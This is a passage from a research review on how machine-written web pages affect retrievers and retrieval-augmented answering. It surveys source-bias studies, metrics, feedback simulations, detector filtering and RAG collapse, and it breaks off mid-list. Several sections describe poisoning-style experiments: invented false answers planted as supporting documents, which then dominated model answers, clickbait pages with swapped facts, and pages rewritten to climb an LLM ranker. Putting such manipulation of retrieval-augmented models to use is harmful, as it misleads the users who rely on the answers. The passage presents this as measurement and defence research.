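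The other four results don't show that AI text is as accurate or as varied in style as human text. With 33 months of data, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be statistically significant. The 95% interval for style runs from roughly −0.11 to 0.54, so the true correlation could be as large as the one for meaning. The test of factual accuracy is even noisier. Fifty fact-checkers each judged claims from five articles, or at most seven or eight articles a month with up to five claims each. A modest rise in errors could easily go undetected in samples that small.

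The style measure may also miss what readers notice. Dolezal and colleagues found that 83% of the US adults they surveyed thought AI was replacing distinct writing styles with a generic voice. Pew Research Center reports that certain punctuation marks, words and phrases are much more common in AI-generated pages. Overlap in three-character sequences could stay the same even if a few such habits spread everywhere.

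A designer can still use the two positive findings to check the added text, by comparing its variety and tone with those of the human pages in the collection. Paraphrases would probably be too varied, because each one keeps the meaning of a single human page, so a thousand paraphrases cover about as many ideas as the thousand originals. Articles that one model writes from scratch with one prompt could be more alike than real AI pages are. It seems reasonable to vary the prompts and models until variety and tone both look about right. The data give no reason to make ordinary added pages less accurate than human ones, so deliberately false text belongs in a separate test.

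These data can't settle which generators to use. The detector sorts text into human-written, AI-assisted and AI-generated, but it doesn't identify the model.

### The first experiments on source bias

Research on source bias shows how much a result can depend on these choices. It began with Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had Llama 2, a model from Meta, rewrite 5,183 abstracts of scientific papers (the SciFact dataset) and 109,739 Wikipedia passages (NQ320K), using only the prompt "Please rewrite the following text". The changes were small. In their example, "also called allelomorph" became "also known as an allelomorph".

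They then mixed the originals and the rewrites in one collection, which gave a pool share of 50%, and ran the datasets' own queries on it. To check the rewrites, people who didn't know which version was which compared 50 pairs from each dataset. They judged the two versions equally relevant to the query in 98% of the Wikipedia pairs and all of the SciFact pairs.

The researchers scored the human and machine documents separately with NDCG, a standard measure of ranking accuracy. If only the top result counts, NDCG is roughly the percentage of queries for which that result is relevant. With H as the score for human documents and M as the score for machine documents, they defined

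Relative Δ = (H − M) / ((H + M) / 2) × 100%

A negative Relative Δ means the retriever ranked machine text higher. With ANCE, a dense retriever, a relevant human abstract came first for 15.3% of SciFact queries and a relevant rewrite for 24.7%, so Relative Δ is −9.4 divided by 20, or −47%. All four dense retrievers ranked machine text higher on both datasets, while BM25 favoured human text, by 23.9% on SciFact. Neural re-rankers, which reorder the results of a first search, favoured machine text by as much as 67.3%.

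The effect is much weaker when the top five results count instead of only the first. For ANCE, Relative Δ shrinks from −47% to −14.2%, probably because both versions of a good document often make the top five. The smaller figure is more relevant to a RAG system that reads five documents, while the larger one applies to a person who clicks only the first link.

*Cocktail* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to 16 datasets, again pairing each human passage with a Llama 2 rewrite. It used rewrites rather than passages generated from the query because a model may have seen the benchmark's queries in training, and because the length of a rewrite is easier to control. Each rewrite can also inherit the relevance label of its original, which saves a lot of labelling. Averaged over the datasets, all ten neural models favoured machine text, by 25 to 36%, while BM25 favoured human text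 by 22%. The more accurate neural models tended to be more biased.

In Cocktail, one model wrote all the machine text, because using several would have cost too much, and all eight dense retrievers were trained on the same dataset, MS MARCO. Source bias may therefore be a less general property of neural search than Cocktail's results suggest.

### Measuring preference with ΔNDSR

NDCG is an awkward measure of preference because it mixes a document's source with its relevance label. In an example from *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, people wrote six of the ten results, including the top two. The machine-written documents still get the higher relevance-based score, 0.93 against 0.68, because nobody had judged whether the top two were relevant.

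The same paper proposes a measure that ignores relevance, the normalized discounted source ratio (NDSR). It gives the document at rank i a weight of

w_i = 1 / log₂(1 + i)

so that higher positions count for more. The human NDSR@k is the total weight of the human documents in the top k, divided by the total weight of all k documents. The machine NDSR@k is the same for machine documents, and

ΔNDSR@k = human NDSR@k − machine NDSR@k

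The result is +1 if all k documents are human and −1 if all are machine-written.

Suppose the top five results are, in order, human, human, machine, machine and human. Their weights are 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, which add up to 2.95. The human documents account for 2.02 of that, or 68.4%, and the machine documents for 31.6%, so ΔNDSR@5 is about +0.37. If the two machine documents moved to the top, ΔNDSR@5 would drop to −0.11, but the exposure share would still be 40%.

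A score of zero means "no preference" only if half of the pool is machine-written. If a share p of the pool is machine-written, a retriever that treats both kinds of text alike will average 1 − 2p, which is +0.26 when p is 37% and −0.33 when p is two thirds. An experiment that varies the share should subtract this baseline. Otherwise, an increase in the amount of machine text will look like a growing preference for it.

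### Why some retrievers prefer machine text

Newer work traces much of the bias to how developers train retrievers. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, noticed that every dense retriever in the 2023 experiment had been trained on MS MARCO, which pairs search queries with passages that annotators marked as relevant. So they tested retrievers that had not yet gone through that training on the same SciFact and NQ320K collections.

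Across four retrievers and two datasets, four of the eight combinations favoured machine text before training on MS MARCO, and seven did afterwards. The retriever Contriever favoured human text before this training, with a Relative Δ of +19.9% on SciFact and +17.7% on NQ320K, and machine text afterwards, with −25.5% and −22.6%. Before the training, another retriever, E5, favoured machine text on SciFact (−117.2%) and human text on NQ320K (+51.0%).

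Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, reached a similar conclusion after testing 13 retrievers on 14 of the Cocktail datasets. The five retrievers trained on large sets of relevance labels had a negative ΔNDSR@5 on every dataset, although 9 of the 70 values were not statistically significant. General-purpose embedding models and retrievers trained without relevance labels had a mix of positive and negative values.

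The team then trained three of the unlabelled retrievers on MS MARCO. They describe the result as a consistent shift toward machine text, but the preference moved in that direction in only 34 of 42 comparisons. In the other eight, the retriever already favoured machine text, and the training weakened that preference. Training on MS MARCO seems to move retrievers toward a mild preference for machine text, whether they favoured it more or less beforehand. E5's change on SciFact, from −117.2% to −37.7%, also fits this pattern.

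Huang and colleagues think retrievers learn a shortcut. The passages that annotators marked as relevant in MS MARCO tend to be more predictable than the rest of the collection and to use slightly more specific words. Machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to favor these traits will score machine text higher even when it is no more relevant.

To test this, they trained new retrievers and varied only the examples of irrelevant passages. ΔNDSR@5 averaged −0.023 when the examples were passages that annotators had marked as relevant to some other query, which made the shortcut of little use in training, and −0.109 when they were similar-looking passages from the whole collection. This is good but not conclusive evidence for the shortcut, because changing the irrelevant examples also changes how hard the training task is, and the less biased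 retriever was also less accurate.

### Does predictability explain it?

The original explanation was based on perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Machine text has lower perplexity than human text, and dense retrievers are built on language models, so they may score predictable text higher. *Perplexity Trap (2025)* develops this idea using rewrites generated at different sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's wording is.

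Perplexity now looks like a minor factor at most. Across about 57.6 million query-document pairs, Huang and colleagues found correlations between perplexity and retrieval score of −0.033 to −0.021. These are negative, as expected, but perplexity accounts for only about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

A weak correlation across all documents could still matter when a retriever chooses between two nearly identical versions of the same passage. Xion and Nejdl tested this by checking, for each pair, whether the version that was more predictable to the retriever also got the higher relevance score. On SciFact, this happened 42.2% of the time for Contriever before training on MS MARCO and 46.1% afterwards, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their perplexity estimate is imperfect because they attached a word-predicting component from an earlier language model to a retriever that later training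 had altered. Still, the two teams, using different methods, both found that predictability is a poor guide to which document ranks higher.

### Word matching and the author of the query

BM25's preference for human text depends on who wrote the query. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* repeats the search on eight datasets, using both the original human queries and versions rephrased by GPT-4. The table uses a measure like ΔNDSR that covers the top 200 results, and positive values again mean a preference for human text.

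| Dataset | BM25 with human queries | BM25 with GPT-4 queries |
|---|---|---|
| ANTIQUE (forum questions) | +0.366 | +0.014 |
| MS MARCO (web search) | +0.346 | +0.194 |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | +0.118 | −0.016 |

BM25 matches words, and language models tend to replace "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically", so their documents match human queries slightly less well and machine queries better. Across the datasets, the difference in vocabulary match correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with the preference of four word-matching retrievers. BM25 also favoured human text, by 0.15, when the collection consisted of human answers and ChatGPT's own answers to the same questions instead of paraphrases.

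Search agents write their own queries, so a test that runs BM25 on queries typed by people would probably overstate how well BM25 protects an agent from machine-written text. The queries in a projected environment should come from whoever will be searching.

### What a result on paraphrases can predict

A source bias measured on paraphrases with one retriever may not hold for other text or for a later retriever. In the 2023 experiment, replacing Llama 2's rewrites of SciFact with ChatGPT's moved Relative Δ toward zero for ANCE (from −47.0% to −31.4%) and BM25 (from +23.9% to zero), but slightly away from zero for Contriever (from −25.5% to −31.6%). Training Contriever on MS MARCO had a much larger effect, moving its Relative Δ by 45 points and reversing the direction of its bias.

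Future retrievers could favour machine text more or less than current ones do. As more of the web becomes machine-written, developers will probably train retrievers on more of it. Xion and Nejdl tried this with Contriever, which reached +96.4% after training on the human version of NQ320K and −49.7% after training on Llama 2's version. But Huang and colleagues found a way to reduce the bias that takes little compute. They average the difference between the numerical representations of machine passages and their human originals, then remove that component from every document. Depending on the retriever, this left between 10% and 67% of the original preference. So a designer who wants to represent 2028 can't safely assume that retrievers will favour machine text by 30%, or even that they will favour it at all.

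It makes more sense to run the actual retriever on at least two kinds of added text. Paraphrases show the effect of wording alone. If articles written from scratch get a larger exposure share than paraphrases at the same pool share, the difference probably comes from their content, length or structure. This split is only approximate, because wording and content can interact, but it would show whether machine pages rank higher because they are better.

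Author labels also need care, because they can affect the model that writes the answer. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* describes tests in which researchers told three language models who had written each source. The labels changed the quality of the models' attributions by 3 to 18%, and the models could favour sources labelled as human. If the human pages in a test keep their bylines and the added pages have none, the citation share may partly measure the effect of bylines.

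### Text from models that don't exist yet

An environment that represents 2028 should contain text from the models of 2028, which nobody can sample. This is the hardest problem in choosing the text, and it has no full solution.

Old machine text stays online, which makes the problem smaller for the stock of webpages. In the stock-flow projection with a yearly turnover of 30%, about 32% of the machine-written pages online in August 2028 were already there in August 2026, another 28% appear in the following year, and 40% in the year after that. A designer can collect the first group from the web instead of imitating it. This helps with questions about old topics, such as Roman aqueducts, but hardly at all with questions about recent events, such as last week's election.

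For the newer pages, one substitute is to generate the same documents with models from several years and extrapolate. The vocabulary measurements in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* give an idea of how well this might work. One is the slope at which word frequency falls among the 2,000 most common words, and a lower number means the text uses those words more evenly. The models are listed in order of release.

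| Text | Human | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum answers (ANTIQUE) | 1.064 | 1.038 | 0.952 | 0.923 |
| Web passages (MS MARCO) | 0.887 | 0.862 | 0.845 | 0.836 |
| Scientific papers (SCIDOCS) | 0.885 | 0.908 | 0.887 | 0.894 |

In the first two rows, each newer model is further from human text than the one before, but the third row has no such trend. Even the first row is hard to extrapolate, because the slope fell by 0.086 and then by 0.029. A straight line and a curve that levels off would give quite different values for 2028. Three models from two companies are also too few to separate the effect of time from the differences between companies.

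Machine writing can change abruptly too. Dolezal and colleagues found that Pangram v3 detected text from OpenAI's chat models but not from davinci-002 and babbage-002, older models that simply continue a text. The detector may have failed because its developers never trained it on such text, but the failure also suggests that chatbots write quite differently from their predecessors. A trend fitted only to the older models would probably not have predicted the change.

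However, some features of machine text do last. The correction that Huang and colleagues developed on Llama 2's rewrites also reduced source preference for text from Qwen3-32B, a much newer model from another company, in 23 of 25 combinations of retriever and dataset. This suggests that the two models' text shares at least some of the features these retrievers respond to.

Repeated rewriting is a cheaper substitute. A model rewrites a page, then repeatedly rewrites its own output, on the theory that each pass exaggerates the traits of machine text. This imitates content that sites copy from each other fairly well. It is a much less convincing stand-in for future models, because it exaggerates today's models' habits, which developers may be trying to remove.

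Repeated passes can also produce changes that no future model would make. In Cocktail, Llama 2's rewrites shortened the average passage in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, from 113 words to 91. If each pass cut the same proportion, five passes would leave 38 words. Much of the content would be gone, so the rewrites could no longer keep the originals' relevance labels. Anyone who uses this method should keep the length constant and check the meaning after every pass.

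The designer can also vary one feature at a time without trying to imitate any particular model. Machine passages in Cocktail are often shorter than the human ones, which might have explained the bias towards them, so Huang and colleagues lengthened the machine passages without changing their meaning. The strength of the preference changed, but retrievers trained on relevance labels still favoured machine text. A designer could vary tone or the similarity between documents in the same way and measure how much each matters. For a new model, the designer would then only need to measure these features in its text and look up the expected effect.

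This approach relies on features that are easy to name, and those may not be the important ones. Perplexity and word specificity both differ between human and machine text, yet they explain almost none of the variation in retrieval scores. The designer could instead run the correction for source bias in reverse, increasing the component that separates machine text from human text rather than removing it. This would make each added document look more machine-like to the retriever without requiring the designer to name any features. But it works only for dense retrievers, and the model that writes the answer would still be reading text from 2026.

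Testing with text from several generations of models seems the best of these substitutes, because the designer can check the method by predicting the newest generator's result from the older ones and comparing the prediction with the actual result. This is a small *hindcast*, a test of a forecasting method on data that already exist. The difference in results between generators is useful even if the prediction fails. If accuracy differs by two points between text from 2023 models and text from 2026 models, the style of 2028 is probably a minor source of error. If it differs by twenty, the designer should report a range of scores.

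## What happens to search results and answers as the machine-written share rises?

In two of the main simulations, machine-written pages came to fill most of the search results, but the accuracy of the answers hardly changed. In *Spiral of Silence* (2024), Chen and colleagues fed models' answers back into a search index for ten rounds. Yu and colleagues added one machine-written page per question in each of twenty rounds. Both teams conclude that steady accuracy can hide damage to the underlying information. Chen and colleagues have good evidence for this, but Yu and colleagues' results also fit less worrying explanations.

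### Feeding answers back for ten rounds

Chen and colleagues took 200 questions from each of four public sets: Natural Questions (real Google queries), WebQuestions, TriviaQA and PopQA. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo and four open models with 6 to 14 billion parameters, all from 2022 or 2023, so the scores themselves are mostly of historical interest. The simulation ran as follows:

1. The team measured the system's performance on a human-written collection.
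2. Each model wrote a 100-word background document for every question from memory, and these documents joined the collection.
3. A retriever picked five documents from the enlarged collection for each question.
4. Each model read those five and wrote a new 100-word document answering the question, using its own knowledge as well.
5. Software deleted giveaway phrases such as "As an AI language model".
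6. The new documents joined the collection, and the process went back to step 3.

Each round added 4,000 documents, five per question. The team tried ten retrieval set-ups: BM25, three dense retrievers, and six combinations of a retriever with a re-ranker. They scored retrieval by top-five accuracy, the percentage of questions for which at least one of the first five documents contained the correct answer. They scored a model's answer as correct if its text contained the correct answer.

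The first batch of machine-written documents improved retrieval on some question sets. Top-five accuracy, averaged over the ten set-ups, rose from 70.9% to 83.0% on TriviaQA because the models could already answer many of the questions and included those answers in their documents. On Natural Questions it barely changed, from 68.7% to 69.0%.

Top-five retrieval accuracy then fell between the first round and the tenth, by an average of 21.4% on Natural Questions and 19.4% on PopQA. These are probably relative changes, since the paper describes a rise from 62.5 to 82.0 as 31.2%. If so, the average for Natural Questions fell from 69% to about 54%. Answer accuracy varied slightly between rounds but stayed about the same overall.

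Human-written text fell below 10% of the top fifty results on all four question sets, but by then the collection held about fifty machine-written documents per question, enough to fill all fifty places. Each was also written to answer that exact question, as few human pages are. The first-round results are more informative. With only five machine-written documents per question, they already made up 34% of BM25's top five on Natural Questions and 81% of the top five for BGE, a dense retriever. Source bias may explain some of that, but the documents' relevance could explain much of it too.

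### Why the answers held up

Answer accuracy stayed level because the retriever stopped returning documents with the correct answer mostly for questions the models were already getting wrong. In the early rounds, a model often answered wrongly even though one or two of its five documents contained the correct answer. By the tenth round, the retrieved documents almost always contained the correct answer when the model was right and almost never did when it was wrong.

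Suppose a model answers 100 of 200 questions correctly in every round. At first, the retriever finds a document with the right answer for all 100 of those questions and for 38 of the others, so top-five accuracy is 69%. Ten rounds later, it still finds one for the first 100 but for only 8 of the others. Top-five accuracy has fallen to 54%, while answer accuracy is still 50%.

The system has become worse, though its answers don't show it. A person reading the search results, or a better model that could have picked out the one correct document, now has less to work with. After a burst in the second round, the rate at which answers switched between right and wrong settled below 1%, so most errors became permanent.

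Chen and colleagues also tested whether better models would stop this process. They ran the loop with BM25 and increasingly capable models, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to GPT-3.5-Turbo and two models with 13 and 14 billion.

| Measure | Natural Questions, round 1 | Round 10 | WebQuestions, round 1 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in top twenty | 68.5% | 47.5% | 66.0% | 58.5% |
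| Human share of top five | 77.7% | 5.8% | 87.0% | 19.2% |
| Answer accuracy | 29.5% | 33.7% | 35.5% | 44.2% |

Answers improved even as retrieval got worse, which is somewhat reassuring if models keep improving. But the team did not run the same sequence of models on a clean collection, where the later models might have improved more. The experiment therefore can't show how much the recycled documents reduced accuracy.

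### Adding one page per question for twenty rounds

Yu and colleagues didn't feed answers back. They generated all the added pages in advance and tested two kinds, in separate runs.

For the first kind, GPT-5-nano summarised a random selection of the ten Google pages for each question. It was prompted to act as a specialist in search-engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of tailoring pages to rank well, and to include rare keywords from those pages. For the second kind, which the team calls the abuse pool, the model wrote a clickbait article without seeing the Google pages, then replaced facts with plausible but wrong ones. A judge model still rated 38% of these pages correct.

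BM25 or GPT-5-nano then ranked the pool. A separate copy of GPT-5-nano read the top ten pages, wrote an answer and cited its sources. Before any seeding, answer accuracy was 68.2% when BM25 ranked the pages and 68.4% when GPT-5-nano did.

| Added pages | Ranker | Pool share | Exposure share | Citation share | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEO summaries | BM25 | 33% | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
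| | | 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% |
| | | 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| SEO summaries | GPT-5-nano | 33% | 45.1% | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| | | 50% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| | | 67% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |
| Misleading pages | BM25 | 33% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 67.9% |
| | | 50% | 24.3% | 0.1% | 66.8% |
| | | 67% | 19.0% | 0.5% | 65.6% |
| Misleading pages | GPT-5-nano | 33% | 0.02% | 0.0% | 66.6% |
| | | 50% | 0.01% | 0.0% | 69.0% |
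| | | 67% | 0.09% | 0.0% | 67.9% |

The SEO summaries always took a larger share of the results than of the pool. BM25 favoured human text in the rewriting experiments, but it favoured these machine-written summaries, probably largely because they contain rare keywords, which BM25 weights heavily.

### A formula for amplification

A single number can describe how strongly a ranker favours the added pages. Let p be the pool share, and suppose each machine-written page has w times the odds of being shown that a human page has. The machine-written pages then carry a total weight of wp and the human pages a total weight of 1 − p, so

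exposure share = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With w = 1 the exposure share equals the pool share. Solving for w, with E as the exposure share, gives

w = [E / (1 − E)] / [p / (1 − p)]

For BM25 and the SEO summaries at a pool share of one half, E is 0.681, so w is 0.681 / 0.319, or 2.13. The other values follow in the same way.

| Pool share | SEO summaries, BM25 | SEO summaries, GPT-5-nano | Misleading pages, BM25 |
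|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.50 | 1.64 | 0.32 |
| One half | 2.13 | 3.17 | 0.32 |
| Two thirds | 2.12 | 2.00 | 0.12 |

If w stays constant, one measurement is enough to predict the exposure share at any other pool share. For BM25 this works well at the upper end. The value of 2.13 from the half-and-half pool predicts an exposure share of 81.0% at two thirds, which matches the measured figure to within a tenth of a point. At a pool share of 37%, the stock-flow projection for 2028, the formula with w = 2.1 gives

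(2.1 × 0.37) / (2.1 × 0.37 + 0.63) = 55%

At 24%, the estimate for August 2026, it gives 40%.

The formula fails at a machine-written share of one third, where w = 2.13 predicts an impossible exposure share of 52%. The pool then has only five added pages, which can fill at most half of the ten places. BM25 returned 4.3 of the five on average. The low value of 1.5 is largely a result of the tiny pool, so the rise from 1.5 to 2.1 is not evidence that the ranker increasingly favors machine text.

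A slightly better model fills the ten places one at a time, with each remaining added page v times as likely to be picked as each remaining original. The value of v is close to the logarithm of the fraction of added pages left out, divided by the logarithm of the fraction of originals left out. For BM25, v is about 2.3, 3.0 and 2.5 at the three pool shares, a smaller relative spread than that of w. In a large index, picking ten results hardly reduces the supply of candidates, so v and w are the same. The predicted exposure share at a pool share of 37% would then be between 57% and 64%.

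Even this version doesn't fit the language-model ranker. Its exposure share rose only from 76% to 80% as the pool share rose from one half to two thirds, whereas w = 3.17 predicts a rise to 86%. Yu and colleagues write that this ranker's exposure share stays above BM25's throughout, but by the last round it is about a point lower. Before extrapolating, it would be best to measure w at two or three pool shares and check that it stays constant.

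The same calculation applies to citations. When BM25 ranked the pages, the answering model's choice of what to cite multiplied a summary's odds by another 1.6 to 1.7. Combined with the advantage from ranking, this gave a summary 3.3 times an original page's odds of being cited when summaries made up one half or two thirds of the pool. At a pool share of 37%, summaries would get 66% of citations. When GPT-5-nano ranked the pages, the extra factor was only 1.1 to 1.4, perhaps because it was also the answering model and had similar preferences in both roles.

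All of these values vary with the prompt, the ranker and which documents count as the pool. Yu and colleagues count only pages collected or written for a given question. Chen and colleagues added five documents per question to a large general collection, so the overall machine-written share was tiny and w would be very large. For a real index, the sensible pool is the set of pages that could plausibly answer the query.

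### When the added pages are false

The misleading pages did little harm in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, but they may have been unusually easy to spot. With GPT-5-nano as the ranker, at most nine of the 10,000 pages returned in any listed round were misleading. Correctness alone can't explain this, since the judge rated 38% of the misleading pages correct and 48% of the originals incorrect. Perhaps the clickbait style of the misleading pages made them easy to detect. Someone trying to manipulate search results would first test drafts against such a ranker, an attack the team leaves to future work.

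Under BM25, the exposure share of misleading pages fell from 24% to 19% while their pool share rose. If every page kept its score, adding more misleading pages could not reduce their number in the top ten. But BM25 recalculates how rare each word is as a collection grows, so words that the misleading pages have in common may have lost weight. Because w is not constant here, the formula shouldn't be used to extrapolate from these rows.

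False documents did far more damage in a variant of the feedback experiment. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo invent wrong answers to each question, chose one at random, and had each of the five models write a document supporting it. These documents replaced the first batch of honest ones. On Natural Questions and PopQA, answers with the planted error then outnumbered correct answers. Later rounds reduced the errors only slightly.

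One likely reason for the difference is that the errors in the earlier experiment agreed with each other. Up to five documents supported the same wrong answer, whereas Yu and colleagues altered each page separately, so errors on different pages would often have contradicted each other. The models were also two generations apart. Testing both old and new models on consistent and inconsistent errors could show which factor matters more.

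### Does steady accuracy hide decay?

Yu and colleagues describe the results with SEO summaries as "deceptively healthy" because accuracy looks fine while source diversity collapses. Accuracy did hold up, at least to within the experiment's noise. The runs with misleading pages and GPT-5-nano as ranker provide an estimate of that noise. In those runs, the answering model saw practically the same ten pages every time, though possibly in a different order, and accuracy still ranged from 66.6% to 69.0%. The SEO summaries changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +2.5 points, which is too little to mean much.

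Accuracy may have held up because the added pages were good. The judge rated 66.8% of them correct, compared with 51.7% of the Google pages. If BM25 picked pages without regard to correctness, the share of pages rated correct among those the answering model read rose from 51.7% to about 64% by the last round.

It is more puzzling that the answers didn't improve too. GPT-5-nano may have known many of them already, since MS MARCO has been public for years, and the team reports no closed-book run. The summaries also draw on the same ten pages as before, so if none of those pages contains the answer, the summaries are unlikely to supply it. Either explanation would make accuracy largely insensitive to improvement or decay here.

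The claim about diversity is based only on the exposure share. The team did not measure how many different facts, websites or viewpoints the results contain. The worry is still plausible, because if three of the ten original pages share an error, many of the summaries may repeat it, and a reader will see what looks like broad agreement among independent sources. Researchers could test this by planting an error on one original page and counting the summaries that repeat it.

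The growth of the pool is another problem, because adding any documents at all can change answers without changing accuracy. Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, kept the model, prompt and retriever fixed and expanded a search index of web pages from one part of a large archive to all seven. They asked 400 questions from Natural Questions twice in each condition, so that they could subtract the ordinary variation between runs:

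excess change = disagreement between the two indexes − disagreement within the same index

A judge model rated two answers as different in meaning 21.1% of the time when they came from different indexes and 10.9% of the time when they came from the same one, a difference of 10.25 percentage points. For 40 of the 400 questions, the system gave the same answer twice with the small index and a different answer twice with the large one. In one case, the answer changed from the ship *The Devastator* to *The Executor*. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because there were almost as many improvements as new errors. On 200 TriviaQA questions, five answers switched in this way and accuracy rose by 1.25 points.

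This result supports the suspicion that accuracy can stay steady while many answers change. It also means that a larger pool can change answers, so even if Yu and colleagues had measured changed answers, they could not have attributed them to machine-written text. Their experiment would need at least two answers per question in each round, as well as the control run with added human pages.

*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of growth by rewriting pages instead of adding them. It simulates website owners who keep editing their pages to move up in a language model's rankings. The simulation used 20 questions in each of six areas, with five to ten pages per question. In each of twenty rounds, a simple statistical model identified which five of 25 features, such as length, similarity to the query or number of statistics, best distinguished the top-ranked tenth of pages.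 GPT-5.4-mini then rewrote about 29% of the other pages to match, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each page's quality.

The winning features became a poorer guide to quality, although the pages did not get noticeably worse or much more alike. The correlation between a page's closeness to the winning profile and its quality score fell in all six areas, by an average of 0.068. For general web questions it fell from 0.202 to 0.095. When the researchers had pages rewritten toward random features instead, the correlation changed by +0.001 for shopping questions, +0.014 for debate questions and −0.036 for news, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main experiment. Rewriting pages to rank higher therefore seems to weaken the correlation in a way that rewriting alone does not, although for news about a third of the decline also appeared with random targets.

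This is better evidence of hidden decay than the accuracy figures from Yu and colleagues, because the pool stays the same size and there is a control for rewriting. But the effect it shows is mild. The correlations were weak to begin with. By the end, answers to general web questions covered 14.6 percentage points less of a checklist of relevant points, but the change was under 3.5 points in every other area, and each area had only 20 questions.

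### The Google pages and the live web

Some of the Google pages that Yu and colleagues started from were probably already machine-written. Graphite, in an analysis republished by the broadcaster KVIA, found that about 14% of the articles ranking in Google were AI-generated. Ahrefs estimated, according to Search Engine Journal, that in June 2026 AI had written 27% of the text on the average first-ranked page and 31% on the average tenth-ranked page. If 14% of the original pages were machine-written, the machine-written share of the pool in the last round was 71% instead of 67%. The values of w are therefore better understood as comparing new, keyword-tuned summaries with whatever Google returned than as comparing machine writing with human writing.

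Graphite's figures also suggest that Google does the opposite of the simulated rankers. Only 7% of first-ranked articles were AI-generated, against 14% of all ranking articles. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a w of about 0.46, so an AI-generated article was roughly half as likely as a human-written one to rank first. The Ahrefs data point the same way, but more weakly. Google had indexed 49% of the pages with the least AI text and 40% of those that were at least 80% AI text. According to Ahrefs' *Google Doesn’t Punish AI Content; It Punishes Bad Content*, pages with low or moderate amounts of AI text also appeared two to three times as often in search results.

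Google's ranking may depend on the sites that host AI-generated pages rather than on the AI writing itself. These pages are more common on sites with few incoming links, and search engines have long used links to judge a site's reputation. The rankers in the simulation used only the text. In a projected environment with a pool share of 37%, w = 2.1 gives an exposure share of 55%, while w = 0.46 gives 21%. The second value applies only to the top position among pages that already rank somewhere, so it is probably too low for a whole page of results. Still, a designer who wants to imitate a commercial search engine should either give the added pages realistic sites and links or measure w on the live engine and adjust the ranker to match.

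The step from results to citations looks more like the simulation. Google's AI Overviews are machine-written summaries that cite sources and appear above the ordinary results. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, found that these summaries cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even at the same search rank. The difference came mainly from citations of pages outside the retrieved results. The detector company Originality.ai found a similar pattern for 29,000 queries on health, finance, law and politics. In Lambert's *10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated*, the AI-generated share was 7.7% for cited pages among the top hundred results and 12.8% for those outside them. A simulated environment that lets the model cite only what a single ranker returns would miss citations from outside the results.

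### Can detectors filter out machine text?

A search system could run an AI-text detector on its results and drop whatever the detector flags. For a detector with sensitivity S and false-positive rate F, filtering multiplies w by

(1 − S) / (1 − F)

This factor is 0.29 at the error rates Visokay and colleagues measured for English pages (S = 72.5%, F = 4.5%). BM25's w would fall from 2.1 to 0.6, and the exposure share at a pool share of 37% would fall from 55% to 26%. For other languages, with S at 36.3% and no false positives, the exposure share would fall only to 44%.

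These estimates describe a single filtering step. As a collection grows, a detector that never changes lets through more and more machine-written documents. After ten rounds of the feedback experiment, there are about fifty machine-written documents per question, and a detector that catches 72.5% of them misses nearly fourteen, more than enough to fill the top five results. To miss fewer than five, a detector would have to catch over 90%.

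Chen and colleagues tested filtering with a detector trained to recognise ChatGPT's answers. In each round, the models saw only the first five documents that the detector classed as human. The human-written share of the top five documents on Natural Questions kept falling throughout, but it was still more than 30% after ten rounds. Without a filter, human text had almost vanished within the first few rounds.

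The detector also worked better on text from some models than from others. It removed most of the text from GPT-3.5-Turbo, Qwen and ChatGLM3, which left more room for text from Llama 2 and Baichuan2. In each new round, models read and reuse the documents that got past a fixed detector, so over time the collection may fill up with text the detector can't recognise. Retraining it on recent documents would help, provided someone can still tell which are machine-written.

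Filtering out text detected as machine-written also made the answers worse on all four question sets, by more than 14% on TriviaQA. Chen and colleagues suspect that the detector removed useful human-written pages. That is probably part of the reason, but machine-written documents had also improved retrieval the most on TriviaQA. Because the filter removes correct machine-written text along with the incorrect, it would make answers worse there even if the detector never made a mistake.

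Filtering for variety took less computation. The team measured how many three-word sequences the top five documents shared, and replaced the most repetitive document with the next one in the ranking when the overlap passed a threshold. Answer accuracy stayed the same or improved, and correct documents disappeared from the results more slowly than without a filter. However, this filter preserved much less human text than the detector did. Which filter is better depends on whether the aim is to keep human writing visible or to keep answers accurate, and neither filter did both in this experiment.

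## What happens when a model retrieves its own earlier writing?

When a model retrieves *self-authored documents*, which are documents generated from its own earlier answers, its new answers usually become almost identical from one attempt to the next. Druck and Smith tested this with three families of models, and 79.6% of their 1,528 simulations ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time. They call this RAG collapse. It depends on self-authored documents and, unlike the model collapse that Shumailov and colleagues described, requires no retraining.

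### Three ways to return the answers

The simulations use 1,019 questions. Most are entity questions, which compare named things such as restaurants, and the rest are more open-ended editorial questions. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because a model that knows the correct answer will already give it every time.

They started GPT-5.2 on pages that ChatGPT had cited for each question, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on pages that Google's AI Overviews had cited. In each round, the model reads its documents and answers the question ten times. A model then expands one or more of these answers into an online article, under an instruction not to change the answer. The three designs differ in what happens to the articles:

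- *Replace All* swaps every document for an article based on one of the previous round's answers, and runs for 10 rounds.
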